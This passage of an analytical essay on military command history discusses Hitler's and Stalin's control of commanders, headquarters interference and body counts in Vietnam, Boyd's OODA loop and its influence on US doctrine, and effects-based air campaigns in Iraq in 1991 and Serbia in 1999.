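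Sponeck's lawyer based his defence on three questions: what the situation was when Manstein refused permission, how it had changed when Sponeck withdrew, and whether Sponeck could assume that his decision fitted Manstein's general plan. These questions are still a good test of whether a subordinate who departs from an order is using his initiative or just disobeying. Sonnenberger points out that Hitler's ban on withdrawals had not reached Sponeck's command when he made his decision.

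Some German generals later thought that the ban had prevented a rout in the first winter. They may have been right, since a single rule is easy to pass on in a crisis and may have steadied units that would otherwise have run. Hitler kept applying it after the crisis had passed. In a study of German defensive tactics, Wray lists the ban, along with weather, terrain, shortages and Soviet tactics, among the reasons commanders could not carry out the flexible defence that their doctrine prescribed.

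By January 1945 Hitler was directing the defence of Poland from a map in Berlin. When the army's high command allowed the army group on the Vistula to abandon Warsaw, he ordered a new directive to hold the city, but by the time it arrived the garrison had destroyed its supplies and was leaving. He suspected sabotage and had three senior staff officers arrested. On 19 January he ordered every commander of a division or larger force to report each intended movement, whether attack or withdrawal, early enough for him to countermand it. Spohn had advised officers to write orders as if no correction could ever reach the front, but commanders now had to wait for Hitler's corrections while Soviet tank armies were averaging 25 to 30 miles a day.

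Hitler's commanders adapted by telling him what he wanted to hear. Ferdinand Schörner, who took over the army group that week, sent in confident reports and ordered one of his armies, which had little left beyond parts of two divisions, to stop the Soviet advance. His reputation for ruthlessness also sometimes let him order retreats that Hitler would have forbidden to anyone else.

Stalin had interfered disastrously in the campaigns of 1941 and 1942, but by the last year of the war he left his commanders a good deal of freedom in how they reached their objectives. His headquarters, the Stavka, set the objectives and starting dates of each front (the Soviet name for an army group) and moved armies between them. In January 1945 Ivan Konev, who commanded one of the fronts in Poland, turned a tank army back along the river Oder to threaten the rear of the Germans defending the mines and factories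 of Upper Silesia. He left them a way out so that they would not destroy the industry in a last stand. He used a similar turn in February to surround Breslau.

The Stavka kept the larger decisions for itself. According to *The Defense of the Reich*, Georgy Zhukov reported on 26 January that he could attack towards Berlin within about a week. Stalin was worried about a thinly held 90-mile gap between Zhukov and the front to his north, and told him to wait until that front's commander, Konstantin Rokossovsky, had come farther west. The Germans scraped together ten divisions and attacked that flank in mid-February, but gave up after gaining two or three miles. Stalin was right about where the danger lay, though he may have overestimated it.

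Central control worked less well in East Prussia, where two fronts were fighting three separate groups of Germans in a small area and got in each other's way. The Stavka eventually abolished one front and put all its units under the other. The freedom in these cases belonged to commanders of whole army groups, so it is not evidence that Soviet captains had any.

### Vietnam

American officers in Vietnam had better communications than any of these commanders. StrategyPage's *The Lessons Of Vietnam Forgotten* (2016) reports that units in earlier wars had used radio mainly to report progress, not to ask permission for every move. By the 1960s the White House could telephone a battalion commander in the jungle. During a fight, he might also have his brigade, division and corps commanders circling above him in helicopters, offering advice or giving orders. The article does not say how often this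 happened, but it reports that the men on the ground strongly disliked it.

The officers overhead could often spot a landing zone or approaching reinforcements sooner than the men below, but they could not see much of the enemy under the trees. A battalion commander talking to three superiors also had less time to talk to his own companies.

Headquarters in Saigon and Washington also followed the war through statistics, because there was no front line whose movement would show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so the number of enemy dead, known as the body count, became a main measure of success. Officers knew that their superiors judged them by it, and some units guessed the number or counted dead civilians as soldiers. Even an accurate count would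 have been misleading, because the enemy often chose when to fight and could keep its losses to a level it could sustain.

From 1967 American advisers also gave thousands of hamlets a monthly letter grade for security, and a computer used the grades to calculate the share of the population living in secure areas. Each adviser could visit only some of his hamlets in a month and was partly grading his own work. By these grades, about two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure places at the end of 1967. A few weeks later, in the Tet offensive, the enemy attacked most of the country's provincial capitals. The grades were never meant to predict an offensive, and many of the hamlets may have been as quiet as the advisers reported, but it was a mistake to use the grades as evidence that the war was being won.

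Better command might not have won the war, which also depended on South Vietnamese politics and on how long the American public would support it. Vietnam is stronger evidence of how a headquarters is affected when it can ask its subordinates for almost anything.

### More information or less need for it

The U.S. Marines took from Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) the idea that a headquarters can choose between processing more information and needing less. Van Creveld, whose book includes a chapter on Vietnam called "The Helicopter and the Computer", sees the history of command as a search for certainty about the enemy, the surroundings and the commander's own forces. To process more information, a headquarters adds channels of communication and staff. To need less, it can drill its troops to do only a few simple things, as Frederick the Great did, or divide the task among forces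 that can each manage mostly by themselves. Van Creveld favours dividing the task.

Van Creveld argues that trying to process more information has no natural end, because certainty always remains out of reach. More reports take longer to sort, and the enemy moves in the meantime, so the staff asks for newer reports. He calls the resulting disorders information pathology. He accepts that modern armies need up-to-date communications and data processing, but argues that these alone will not produce a working command system. One such disorder was clear in Vietnam, where headquarters asked for figures that it could add up, and units put effort into supplying them that might have gone into finding out what was happening.

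He also writes that a commander needs a "directed telescope", his own means of looking at any part of the battlefield he chooses, because regular reports become more uniform and less informative as each level summarizes them for the next. Napoleon sent trusted officers to look for themselves and report directly to him. A general in a helicopter over Vietnam could see the fighting well, but he also had a radio and was tempted to use what he saw to run the company below him. Drone video has since created the same temptation for officers who are nowhere near the fighting.

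Fighter Command is the hardest case for van Creveld's argument, because Dowding succeeded by processing more information. He had radar stations, a thousand observer posts and rooms full of people to handle the reports. But his need for information was limited, at least by day. A controller needed to know where a raid was, its height, rough size and direction, and where his own squadrons were. Beyond that, further reports would rarely have changed his order. Each raid also posed much the same problem as the last, so the RAF could design the system around a short list of questions and practise answering them. When bombers came at night, those questions became harder to answer, and the RAF had to look for more information again.

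The Filter Room, however, fits his argument well. According to the publisher's summary at Schweitzer Online, he concludes that progress in command has usually come less from more advanced technology than from ways around the limits of existing technology. The RAF overlapped the inaccurate radar stations it had and removed the errors before they reached anyone who had to make a decision, rather than waiting for a station that could locate a raid accurately by itself.

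Fighter Command can be cited both for and against van Creveld's thesis. This points to a weakness in the thesis, since almost any headquarters that works can, with some ingenuity, be described as having arranged to need less information. His claim that the search for information never ends is easier to test, and Fighter Command is a fairly clear exception to it. His argument is stronger when a commander cannot list his questions beforehand, as Westmoreland could not.

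The Red Army needed less information for a cruder reason. When Konev attacked on 12 January 1945, he sent five armies, two tank armies and more than a thousand tanks against a front held by three German divisions, with an estimated 420 guns to the mile on the main sector. His men had broken through by noon. A headquarters with that much superiority can be wrong about much of what the enemy is doing and still succeed. The Stavka could leave the details to Konev because few mistakes on his part would have lost the battle. It also had time, and could halt a front for weeks while its neighbour caught up. An army with fewer men or less time would have needed to know much more about the Germans before it attacked.

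## Boyd's OODA loop and the American adoption of mission command

American officers who had served in Vietnam knew how badly a headquarters with good radios could interfere with the units below it. Some of them later explained the problem with a theory from John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot who served in the U.S. Air Force from 1951 to 1975, taught air tactics, and helped design the F-15 and F-16. After he retired, he read military history in the Pentagon library and turned it into briefings for officers, politicians and journalists. He constantly revised the slides and never published them, so most people learned his ideas from his talks or from circulated copies. The Air Force's university press eventually printed the briefings as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

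Boyd's best-known idea, the OODA loop, describes a fight as a cycle in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by making sense of what it has seen, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the result. He argued that one side can throw the other into confusion by going through the loop faster, and he used this argument to explain why armies should let junior officers make decisions.

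### Inside an opponent's loop

The idea grew out of aircraft design. *Fast transients* (2010), on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's work, explains that designers until the late 1960s had concentrated on gaining energy, which let an aircraft fly higher and faster. Boyd wanted a fighter with what he called fast transients, one that could also lose energy quickly, so that the pilot could switch between gaining and losing it while turning more tightly than his opponent. He then generalized the point to all conflict, advising people to operate at a faster tempo than their adversaries or inside their time scales. According to a reader's comment on the same site's *Bookends* (2016), he listed only observing, deciding and acting in a 1977 interview, and added orientation over the next few years.

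An invented dogfight shows what "inside" means. Blue is turning right with Red behind him. Blue's pilot needs two seconds to see a change, make sense of it, choose a move and begin it, and Red's pilot needs three. Red sees the right turn and decides on a tighter one, but his aircraft doesn't respond until three seconds have passed. Blue reversed to the left at two seconds, so Red is now pulling hard the wrong way. Red looks again, sees the left turn, and rolls left at six seconds. Blue has been braking since four seconds, so Red shoots past him. In his third cycle Red cannot see Blue, and he has to dive or turn on a guess while Blue moves in behind him.

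Each of Red's moves was a sensible response to what he had last seen, but the first was one manoeuvre out of date and the second was two, so his position got worse the longer he kept responding. Van Creveld compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two his opponent makes. Boyd put more weight on the mental effect. The slower pilot can no longer form a picture that fits what is happening, so he overreacts to some things and ignores others. On the Meuse in 1940, General Martin heard about the German crossing at least seven hours after it had begun, so any order he gave that morning was out of date in the same way as Red's moves.

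If Red has met this trick before, he recognizes Blue's reversal as the start of an attempt to make him overshoot, and he climbs to lose speed and stay behind. He still needs three seconds for each cycle, but this no longer hurts him much because he has anticipated the next move. This is why Boyd came to regard orientation as the most important stage.

### Orientation and implicit guidance

Boyd drew the full loop in June 1995. In the corrected diagram in Air University's *Errata*, observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of one's own actions. Orientation has five parts: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and taking ideas apart and recombining them. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, because a commander who orders an attack on a weak point assumes that the point is weak, and the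 attack shows whether it is.

The diagram also has two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control". According to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, they run from orientation straight to observation and to action. The arrow to observation means that what people already believe affects where they look. The arrow to action skips the decision stage. A driver who sees a child run into the road brakes without weighing alternatives, and a well-trained tank crew can respond to an ambush in much the same way. On this account, experienced people are fast largely because they don't have to make an explicit decision. The drawback is that a habit formed in one kind of situation will also be triggered by another that only looks similar.

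Boyd had examined how such habits go wrong in "Destruction and Creation", a September 1976 essay that does not mention the loop. He argued that people understand the world by breaking old concepts into parts and building new ones from the pieces. A later briefing gives the example of a snowmobile made from a skier's skis, a boat's outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tank's rubber treads. To think of it, a person has to stop seeing the handlebars as part of a bicycle.

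The essay then claims that continually refining a concept from within makes it fit reality less and less well. Boyd based this claim on three results in logic and physics. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg showed that the product of the uncertainties in a particle's position and velocity cannot fall below a tiny constant divided by its mass. The second law of thermodynamics states that disorder increases in a closed system.

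These results do not support the conclusion. A staff's picture of the enemy is not a formal system of arithmetic, and Heisenberg's limit for a twenty-tonne tank is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ square metres per second, far too small to affect planning. The claim is more plausible as an observation about people. A staff can spend months improving the details of a plan without asking whether the enemy will behave as the plan assumes, and French planners did something like this with the methodical battle in the 1930s.

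### The evidence from Korea

Boyd's favourite example was the air war over Korea, where American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. The MiG climbed and accelerated better, yet the U.S. Air Force claimed about ten MiGs for every Sabre lost. Boyd explained this ratio by arguing that Sabre pilots completed the loop faster, because their bubble canopy let them see more and their hydraulic controls let them change manoeuvre sooner. Stephen Robinson, an Australian officer and military historian, repeated this account in a 2021 book. He withdrew it in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* after another historian told him that the ratio was almost certainly wrong.

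There is no agreed replacement for the figure. Kenneth Werrell reduced it to 8.2 to one, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson to 5.8, and Thomas Cleaver to between 1.1 and 1.5. Dildy and Thompson's breakdown by opponent is more useful than any of these totals. They estimate that Sabres shot down only 1.4 MiGs for each loss against two elite Soviet divisions, and about nine against everyone else. The MiG had the same canopy and controls in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the pilots and the conditions they fought in.

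Some of the American successes had little to do with dogfighting. Almost half the losses of two other Soviet divisions between January and August 1952 came during takeoff or landing, because Sabre pilots waited above the airfields. Some MiGs went into a spin at very high speed and crashed without an American firing at them. Soviet pilots also had orders not to cross the coast, so damaged Sabres could escape out to sea.

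When an Army critic, Roger Spiller, questioned the Korean evidence in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the loop came from anomalies in the flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes. That may be true, and Robinson notes that Boyd stopped quoting a ratio during the 1980s. But Korea was the example that persuaded other people. The British strategist Colin Gray cited the ten-to-one figure when he ranked Boyd among the outstanding general theorists of strategy. Commoncog's *Much Ado About the OODA Loop* quotes an admirer who went further and called the briefings the twentieth century's most original thinking in the military arts.

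Without the ten-to-one ratio, Korea provides very little support for the loop. The gap between the elite Soviet pilots and the others fits Boyd's later emphasis on orientation, since experienced pilots read a fight better. But air forces knew long before Boyd that experience mattered, so his theory would have to predict something more specific for the gap to count as evidence for it.

### Holding a fast army together

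"Patterns of Conflict", Boyd's longest briefing, applies the loop to armies. Every level from platoon to theatre has its own loop, and higher levels have longer loops because they have to consider more events. An army that waits for its top level to decide therefore moves at the pace of its slowest loop. Boyd proposed letting the lower levels work at their own faster rhythm within the larger, slower pattern set by the levels above.

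The danger is that the army falls apart, as the German right wing did in 1914. Boyd looked for a remedy in the German army of the Second World War, relying heavily on General Günther Blumentritt's description of an officer corps with exactly the same training and way of thinking. In "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd argued that such a system works because its members can leave much unsaid. Short orders save time and reveal less to an enemy who is listening.

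Boyd described a mission as a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve his superior's purpose, and the superior agrees to leave him the method. Before accepting, the subordinate may object that the task is not feasible or that he lacks the means for it. Boyd saw that such a contract does not co-ordinate the subordinate with his neighbours, so he used the *Schwerpunkt*, German for the focus of the main effort, to do this. If everyone knows which unit's success matters most, a neighbour can decide for himself when to help it and when to carry on with his own task.

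Kluck and Bülow kept having to choose between supporting a neighbour and continuing the wide turning movement. A clear statement of which army was making the main effort might have settled some of those choices. Blumentritt's remedy would have helped them less, because both generals had spent their careers in an army with strong common training and still disagreed about what the campaign was for.

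Boyd was scathing about the American alternative, which he described as more sensors, computers and communications tied into one giant, fully informed system. He blamed top-down control for failures including the British attack on the Somme in 1916 and Desert I, the abandoned attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. In his version, command means giving clear direction that everyone can see, and control means only finding out what is happening, without interfering. He ended the briefing by proposing to replace "command and control" with "appreciation and leadership".

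Boyd took his model of a good headquarters from van Creveld's account of General Yeshayahu Gavish, who led the Israeli forces in Sinai in 1967. Gavish flew between his units by helicopter, listened to their radio networks, and had staff officers in half-tracks follow two of his divisions and report to him directly. He once corrected a completely false impression of the battle that was forming at a brigade headquarters. Gavish was well informed, so Boyd evidently objected to what headquarters tended to do with their knowledge, not to how much they had.

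### Objections

Boyd chose his history to suit his argument. Much of his evidence about German command comes from postwar statements by Blumentritt and another general, Hermann Balck, and neither was a neutral judge of their own army. The generals who moved fastest in 1940, Guderian and Rommel, repeatedly broke the kind of contract that Boyd admired. One of his slides lists a dozen successful blitzkriegs and five failures, but it counts the German invasion of Russia in 1941 as a success and the winter that followed as a separate failure. It also lists the Soviet attack on Manchuria in 1945 as a success, which suggests that an army could win in this style with little delegation below its front commanders.

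The theory is also vague. A pilot's reaction time can be measured, but an army has thousands of overlapping loops and there is no agreed way to time them. Observers can therefore credit any victory to the winner being inside the loser's loop, as generals and news presenters did after the Gulf War of 1991. If the winner turns out to have been slower, the theory's admirers can say that the winner was better oriented. Robinson points out that the recent detailed histories of the Sabres and MiGs do not use the loop, although it ought to be easiest to apply to air combat.

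The most common criticism of the loop is that it confuses speed with judgment. A commander who hurries may just make mistakes sooner. Erich Hartmann, the German pilot with the most credited victories in history, used a four-step cycle: see, decide, attack, then break away or take what he called a coffee break. He learned it from a leader who could not manage violent turns because of a wounded arm and so watched each fight before deciding whether to join it. Hartmann won by attacking only when he could achieve surprise and avoiding the rapid exchange of manoeuvres on which Boyd based his loop.

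Boyd's defenders reply that the critics are attacking a simplified version of his theory. INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, notes that people often reduce his work to the claim that the side with the shorter loop always wins, and that he hated simplifications. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings, complains that the usual diagram of four arrows in a circle is not Boyd's and leaves out most of the idea. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a long study of Boyd's sources, stresses that a fighter in Boyd's theory needs a wide repertoire of moves and must switch between them accurately as well as quickly. Boyd himself warned in his "Organic Design" slides that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to chaos.

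The defence is fair to Boyd's later work, but he helped create the simple version himself. His early slides recommend a faster tempo as the way to win. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he settled on the full diagram only after a great many versions. The manuals that absorbed his ideas in the 1980s came out years before the full diagram, which Robinson judges has had little influence.

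### Into the manuals

The 1976 edition of the U.S. Army's main field manual concentrated on defending West Germany against a larger Soviet army, largely by moving firepower to wherever the attack fell. In 1982 the Army replaced it with a doctrine called AirLand Battle, under which commanders were to attack the enemy's follow-on forces as well as those in contact, and to rely on initiative, depth, agility and synchronization. Agility meant acting faster than the enemy, which is close to Boyd's thinking. Initiative meant that junior leaders should act within the commander's intent without waiting for permission. The 1986 edition kept all four principles.

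It is hard to say how much of the Army's new doctrine came from Boyd. Hammond reports that Boyd often talked with Donn Starry and Huba Wass de Czege, who led the work on it. But Hammond is an admirer as well as a biographer, and the Army could also draw on German experience and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Boyd disliked the doctrine's inclusion of synchronization, which means arranging the actions of many units to take effect together. His theory suggests why, since a fast unit that has to keep time with the rest of the army slows to the pace of the headquarters doing the arranging. But the Army had reasons to keep synchronization, because badly timed artillery fire and air strikes are of little use and may hit their own side.

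Boyd had much more direct influence on the Marine Corps. According to Hammond, he taught every officer who passed through the Corps' basic course at Quantico over five years, and he worked with General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly to win the Marines over to manoeuvre warfare. Manoeuvre warfare tries to stop the enemy's force from working as a whole by hitting its weak points quickly and unexpectedly, whereas attrition warfare tries to destroy the force piece by piece. William Lind, one of Boyd's closest followers, explained the method in a 1985 handbook that used Korea as its main example.

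Gray became the head of the Marine Corps in 1987 and issued the manual *Warfighting* in 1989. The manual made manoeuvre warfare the Corps' official philosophy. This philosophy relied on mission-type orders, the commander's intent and a focus of effort (the Marines' version of the *Schwerpunkt*) to keep units working together. The Corps kept it when revising the manual in 1997. Marine Corps University Press (2025) has since published its own edition of Boyd's briefings.

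*MCDP 6*, the U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual on command and control, used Boyd's loop to describe how a commander works. Its source notes also show a change in what control meant. The official joint definition had been pressure exerted to make sure that a person or group responds as directed. The Marines added the idea of control as feedback, citing Boyd's "Organic Design" and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring it and adjusting the heating. In the same way, information from the front lets a commander adjust his actions, and his subordinates also exercise control when they report that an order no longer makes sense.

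The manual takes from van Creveld the choice between processing more information and needing less, which is also a choice between pursuing certainty and learning to act without it. The Marines preferred learning to act without it. Boyd's loop gave them another reason to do so, since a commander who waits to be sure lets the enemy act again and may fall further behind with each cycle.

### When the centre is fast

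Boyd's argument for delegating depends on whether a report can reach headquarters, someone there can decide, and an order can come back before the situation changes. By Lossberg's figures from the First World War, sending the report and the order took sixteen to twenty hours, not counting the time needed to decide, so the battalion commander at the front had to make the decision. In Fighter Command in 1940, the controller on the ground was better informed than the pilots until they sighted the bombers, so the same reasoning supports central direction for most of an interception.

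Faster radios do not by themselves make a headquarters faster. Boyd argued that higher levels of command are slower because they must consider more events, and a general in a helicopter over Vietnam had to consider several battalions at once. Fighter Command's controllers could keep up because each handled a few squadrons and a short list of questions. A headquarters that could follow a great many events at once, as a fast enough machine might, would not have this delay. It could also more easily keep its units in harmony, since it could direct them all from one picture. On tempo alone, Boyd's theory would then favour central control. His examples of failed central control do not refute this, because the headquarters at the Somme and behind Desert I were neither fast nor well informed.

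Boyd's other arguments do not depend on tempo. Units that share an understanding can carry on when the enemy jams their radios, but a headquarters that relies on those radios can no longer direct them. A headquarters that has misread the enemy passes its mistake to every unit it directs, and a faster one does so sooner. Boyd's 1976 essay matters more here than the loop, because someone has to notice the mistake, and the people most likely to do so are those who see something different from what headquarters sees.

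Boyd wanted officers who thought alike, so that they could cooperate without talking, but he also wanted people with different skills who would see different things, and he never quite reconciled the two. He proposed putting them through the same wide range of experiences until they formed similar images of the world. That would help them understand one another quickly, but it would also make them more likely to share the same mistakes, as French generals did in 1940, when their common outlook led them to expect the wrong battle.

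## Effects-based operations in the air campaigns of 1991 and 1999

While the Marines were writing delegation into their manuals, a small group of American air planners was developing effects-based operations (EBO), a method that gave one headquarters a great deal to work out. Planners using EBO start from a change they want in how the enemy functions or behaves and work back to the actions most likely to produce it, so they must understand how the enemy works. The method had its first large test in January 1991, when an American-led coalition attacked Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August.

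### Warden's five rings

The planners took their model from Colonel John Warden of the Air Force staff in the Pentagon. Warden described a hostile state as a system of five concentric rings. The leadership was at the centre, surrounded by essential industries such as electricity and oil, then transport, then the population, and finally the armed forces in the field. An army usually has to fight through the outer ring to reach the others, but aircraft can fly over it. Warden therefore wanted aircraft to strike the inner rings directly, above all the leadership, since only the leaders can decide to give in.

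The idea was much older than Warden. Deptula (2001), in *Effects-Based Operations*, traces it to Lord Montague, who warned in 1909 that air attacks on Parliament, the main railway stations, the telephone exchange and the stock exchange could paralyse Britain. Between the world wars, instructors at the U.S. Army's air school looked for systems, such as electric power, that many factories depended on. The bombers of the Second World War could not carry out these ideas. Only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of them. The campaign against German aircraft and ball-bearing factories took seven months, the one against transport took five, and the one against oil took six. While the bombers attacked one system, the Germans could repair the others.

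David Deptula, an Air Force officer who had worked for Warden, wrote the daily attack plans for the war against Iraq. Targeting officers normally worked out how many bombs would do a given amount of damage to a target, and the staff measured success by counting the targets damaged that much. Deptula instead judged success by whether the system the target belonged to had stopped working.

On 15 February 1991, an intelligence report concluded that the air campaign had missed its objective for electricity because some power stations had not suffered the required percentage of damage. But Baghdad had no power and there was little elsewhere. The planners knew this and had already cut their attacks to the few needed to keep the grid down. Deptula adds that some Iraqi managers had shut down their own plants so that nobody would bomb them.

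### Attacking in parallel

Earlier air forces generally attacked in sequence. They bombed the early-warning radars, then the airfields and operations centres, then the guns and missiles around the most valuable targets, and finally the targets themselves. Each step took time, and large formations had to protect the few aircraft carrying bombs.

Deptula compared sequential attack to a string of lights wired in series, where the current has to pass through each bulb to reach the next. In a parallel circuit, the current reaches all the bulbs together. Parallel attack means striking all the enemy's important systems across the whole country at about the same time, and quickly enough that the enemy cannot repair one while the attacker is busy with another.

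Two inventions made effects-based operations practical in 1991. Laser-guided bombs let one aircraft do what had once taken a large formation, and stealth, which makes an aircraft hard for radar to detect, let it reach defended targets without an escort. Deptula compares two attacks from the opening hours of the campaign. One force sent 41 aircraft, including three drones, against an airfield near Basra. Only eight of them bombed the airfield, hitting three points, while the rest protected those eight. At about the same time, 20 F-117 stealth aircraft were to strike 37 points elsewhere in Iraq.

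The plan for the first 24 hours listed 152 separate targets, not counting army units and missile sites, with more than 50 to be attacked in the first 90 minutes. Coalition aircraft flew over 1,300 offensive sorties (flights by one aircraft) that day. By Deptula's count, the American Eighth Air Force had attacked only 124 different targets between its first heavy raid in August 1942 and the end of 1943. His figure of 152 counts planned targets, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* describes all of them as attacked. The campaign soon slowed somewhat. A briefing chart shown to the American defense secretary in Riyadh listed only 11 "effect flying days" in the first 23, and Deptula includes bad weather, mobile missile launchers and late damage reports among the causes of delay.

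The planning was highly centralized. Deptula and a few colleagues worked in a room in Riyadh known as the Black Hole, and their master attack plan set the targets, timings, aircraft and sometimes the weapons. Centralized planning was reasonable for an opening attack because hundreds of aircraft had to use the same airspace in the right order. Landing tables suit amphibious assaults for a similar reason.

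EBO does not in principle require so much central planning. An order to keep the power off in Baghdad for a week resembles Spohn's order to cover the regiment's left flank, since both state a result and leave the method open. In the Black Hole, however, the planners also chose the method, partly because only they could see how one attack would affect the others.

### Sixteen aircraft for two bunkers

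The best-documented example of effects-based operations concerns the sector operations centres from which Iraq controlled its air defences. In August 1990 intelligence officers told the planners about two of these centres, one in Baghdad and one at Tallil air base in the south, each with two underground bunkers. According to Deptula's 2021 paper *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign*, the bunkers lay under 37 feet of concrete, earth and rock.

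Weapons specialists calculated that reaching each bunker would take eight 2,000-pound bombs, dropped one after another into the same hole. Each centre had two bunkers and so needed sixteen bombs, or eight F-117s carrying two each. The planners had sixteen F-117s, and the plan they showed to General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, on 17 August used all of them against two targets.

At the end of the month, Deptula read a detailed report on the Iraqi air defence system while waiting in Bahrain for a replacement aircraft. The system had four sector centres, each with three to five smaller interceptor centres that could take over its work. Destroying the four sector centres alone would have taken 32 F-117s, and the interceptor centres could still have run the defences.

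Back in Riyadh, he imagined a 2,000-pound bomb exploding at the other end of the building where he was sitting. He and his colleagues would probably survive, but they would certainly leave. So the coalition did not have to destroy the Iraqi centres, only stop people working in them for the few hours when aircraft visible to radar were crossing their sectors. The F-117 wing's commander told him that 34 of the 35 live bombs his pilots had dropped so far had been direct hits, so he could rely on a few bombs to hit their targets.

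According to Deptula's 2001 paper, by 6 September the plan put no more than two F-117 loads, or four bombs, on any sector centre. In the 2021 account, Deptula recalls using mostly one bomb for each facility. The aircraft he saved went to interceptor centres, stores of biological and chemical weapons, and other important targets. The final plan for the first day had 42 F-117 sorties making 76 attacks.

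The magazine version compares the 76 target lines in the final plan with the original two targets, which overstates the gain. A target that appears on two lines counts twice, and the final plan had 42 sorties where the first had sixteen. Attacks per sortie rose roughly fourteenfold, from one-eighth to about 1.8, and some of that gain probably came from adding targets that would never have needed sixteen bombs. The saving on the sector centres is easier to defend. Deptula cut the bombs for each centre from sixteen to four, three-quarters less effort, without any new aircraft or weapon.

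His reasoning was sound partly because he had little to predict. He had to judge how people in a shaken building would behave over the next few hours, which he could do fairly well by imagining himself among them. Even if he was wrong and the staff stayed at their posts, they would have had to work with damaged equipment and cut cables. Predicting how a government would respond to weeks of bombing is much harder.

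### What the bombing achieved in Iraq

After the war, the U.S. Air Force published the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a large study of what the campaign had done. In *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), RAND analyst Paul Davis drew on the survey for a scorecard that compares the planners' aims with the results.

| Target | What the planners wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | Early control of the air | The system broke down, though guns and missiles stayed dangerous at low altitude. The Iraqi air force did not fight and eventually fled to Iran. |
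| Electricity and oil | A national blackout with little lasting damage, and no fuel for the army | The grid shut down quickly, with some unintended damage. Refining fell by 94 per cent, but only a fifth of fuel and lubricants was lost. |
| Leadership and communications | A disrupted government, with Saddam Hussein cut off from his people and troops | The leadership survived, and the amount of disruption is unknown. Telecommunications fell substantially but continued. |
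| Unconventional weapons and Scud missiles | An end to the programmes, and no launches | Some chemical weapons were lost. The nuclear programme was merely "inconvenienced", and missile launches fell somewhat. |
| Railways and bridges | No supplies reaching Kuwait | The bridges came down, but the Iraqis found ways round them. |
| Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops | Half their fighting power gone before the ground attack | The effect was much smaller than intended, though the attacks may have pinned them in place. |

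The 1991 campaign did best against air defences and electricity, networks whose parts the planners could largely identify and whose failure they could soon detect. It was least effective where the planners lacked information. American intelligence did not discover the extent of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical programmes until after the war, so the planners could not have put much of them on a target list.

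The "unknown" result for leadership is awkward for Warden, who had put leadership in the central ring. The attacks may well have made it harder for Saddam to govern, but the planners could not tell. They could reduce the attacks on electricity because agencies in Washington sent them a daily fax about the state of the grid. They had no comparable information on when they had disrupted the Iraqi government enough, or whether more bombing would disrupt it further. The United States also ended the war expecting Iraqis to overthrow Saddam, but he remained in power.

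In 1991 the coalition destroyed the bridges it targeted, but the Iraqis went around them, so physical damage alone did not ensure the intended effect. General James Mattis later based his case against effects-based operations on this difference between systems that planners can map and enemies who adapt.

Some of the most useful effects came from Iraqi soldiers' own decisions. Tank crews learned that staying in their tanks was dangerous and began resting elsewhere. Deserters correctly told interviewers that their units would surrender at the first opportunity. Some officers said they had not used chemical weapons because they thought it would be suicidal. All these men were responding to what bombing had done, or could do, to people like them, so the effects depended on much ordinary destruction.

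The war was also a poor test of Warden's theory. Some airmen thought the enemy's centre of gravity, the thing on which his strength depends, was the leadership, while other officers thought it was the Republican Guard. Davis points out that the coalition had enough aircraft to attack almost everything, so it never had to choose. He also thinks people often use the term circularly. If the centre of gravity is whatever brings the enemy down when attacked, the theory cannot be wrong, but it does not help a planner find the centre of gravity beforehand. In some wars there may be nothing suitable to bomb. North Korea drew much of its support from outside its borders, and Iraq had stocked so many supplies near the front that attacks on its supply lines made little immediate difference.

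### Why Milosevic gave in

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia to stop the forces of Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. He held out for eleven weeks, although according to Davis nearly everyone at the top of the alliance had expected him to give in almost at once.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had long been confident that he understood Milosevic. Early in the crisis General Joseph Ralston, the second most senior American officer, asked him what would happen if the threat of air attack did not deter Milosevic. Clark replied that it would work, because he knew Milosevic as well as anyone did. Ralston pressed him to suppose that it didn't. The threat succeeded that time, but the following year Milosevic refused to concede even when he was bombed, so Clark's correct prediction in the first crisis was a poor guide to the second.

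Deptula accepts that political limits kept the campaign from being a pure case of parallel attack, and that nobody can know exactly how Milosevic reached his decision, but he still gives most of the credit to air power. He cites a NATO spokesman who said the alliance could turn the lights off and on in Belgrade, and hopefully in the heads of Belgrade's leaders too. Davis doubts there was a single reason. The bombing was becoming more effective, NATO was visibly preparing ground forces, political trouble was growing within Serbia, and Milosevic may simply have been exhausted.

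Davis's account is more plausible, though the bombing still mattered. NATO had no troops fighting in Kosovo, so air attack was the main force it was using, and it is hard to imagine Milosevic conceding without it. But several pressures were growing at the same time, and we cannot tell from his surrender which of them changed his mind. The threat of invasion may have worked by making him imagine losing a ground war.

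Kosovo is also weak evidence about EBO because, by Davis's account, NATO used its aircraft inefficiently for most of the campaign. Air Force generals disliked the way they had to fight and were no more confident of success than anyone else. Most of the munitions NATO used were unguided. Deptula writes that nearly 7,000 of 16,500 were guided, but his note gives 16,587 as the number of unguided ones. The guided share was therefore about 29 per cent, although guided weapons struck 64 per cent of the aimpoints.

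### Planning without prediction

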